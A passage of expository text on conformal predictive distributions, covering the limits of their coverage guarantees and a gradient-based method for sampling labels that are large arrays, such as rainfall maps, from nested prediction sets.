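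The bounds apply only to the average distribution of F(Y), not to the density at any particular price. When the score is the price minus the prediction, every house gets a density of the same shape, only shifted, even if its price is much harder to predict than other houses' prices. Tudor and colleagues also describe a score that lets the shape vary, but the estimated quantiles could then cross, in which case the bound would no longer apply. They saw no crossings in their experiments.

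Other uses need random samples of a label that is a large array of numbers, such as a rainfall map or storm track, and has no ordinary distribution function. Harris (2026), in *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions*, constructs samples from the conformal prediction sets, which are nested as the level rises. For each sample, the method draws a random level between 0 and 1, then picks a point on the boundary of the prediction set at that level. To reach the boundary, it starts from an arbitrary point and moves it in the direction in which the score changes fastest, until the score equals the set's threshold. This requires a differentiable score but no further training.

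With n calibration cases, the resulting distribution gives each conformal set at the levels 1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), …, n/(n+1) exactly its stated probability. The coverage guarantee still holds, so 90% of the samples lie in a set that contains the true label with probability at least 90%. If the label is a single number and the score is the label minus the prediction, each boundary is a single point, and the samples follow the ordinary conformal distribution.

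With other scores, the guarantee allows very different distributions. Suppose the score is the size of the error, the prediction is 8 days, and the 90% set runs from 2 to 14. The boundary consists of the points 2 and 14, and the guarantee does not determine how often a sample should land on each. Choosing evenly gives a distribution centred on 8 days. Always choosing the upper point leaves the probability of every conformal set unchanged but makes a stay of more than 8 days certain. Harris acknowledges that many distributions are compatible with the same prediction sets and that they can differ substantially in forecasting skill. The probability of any event other than the prediction sets depends on how the forecaster chooses the starting points.
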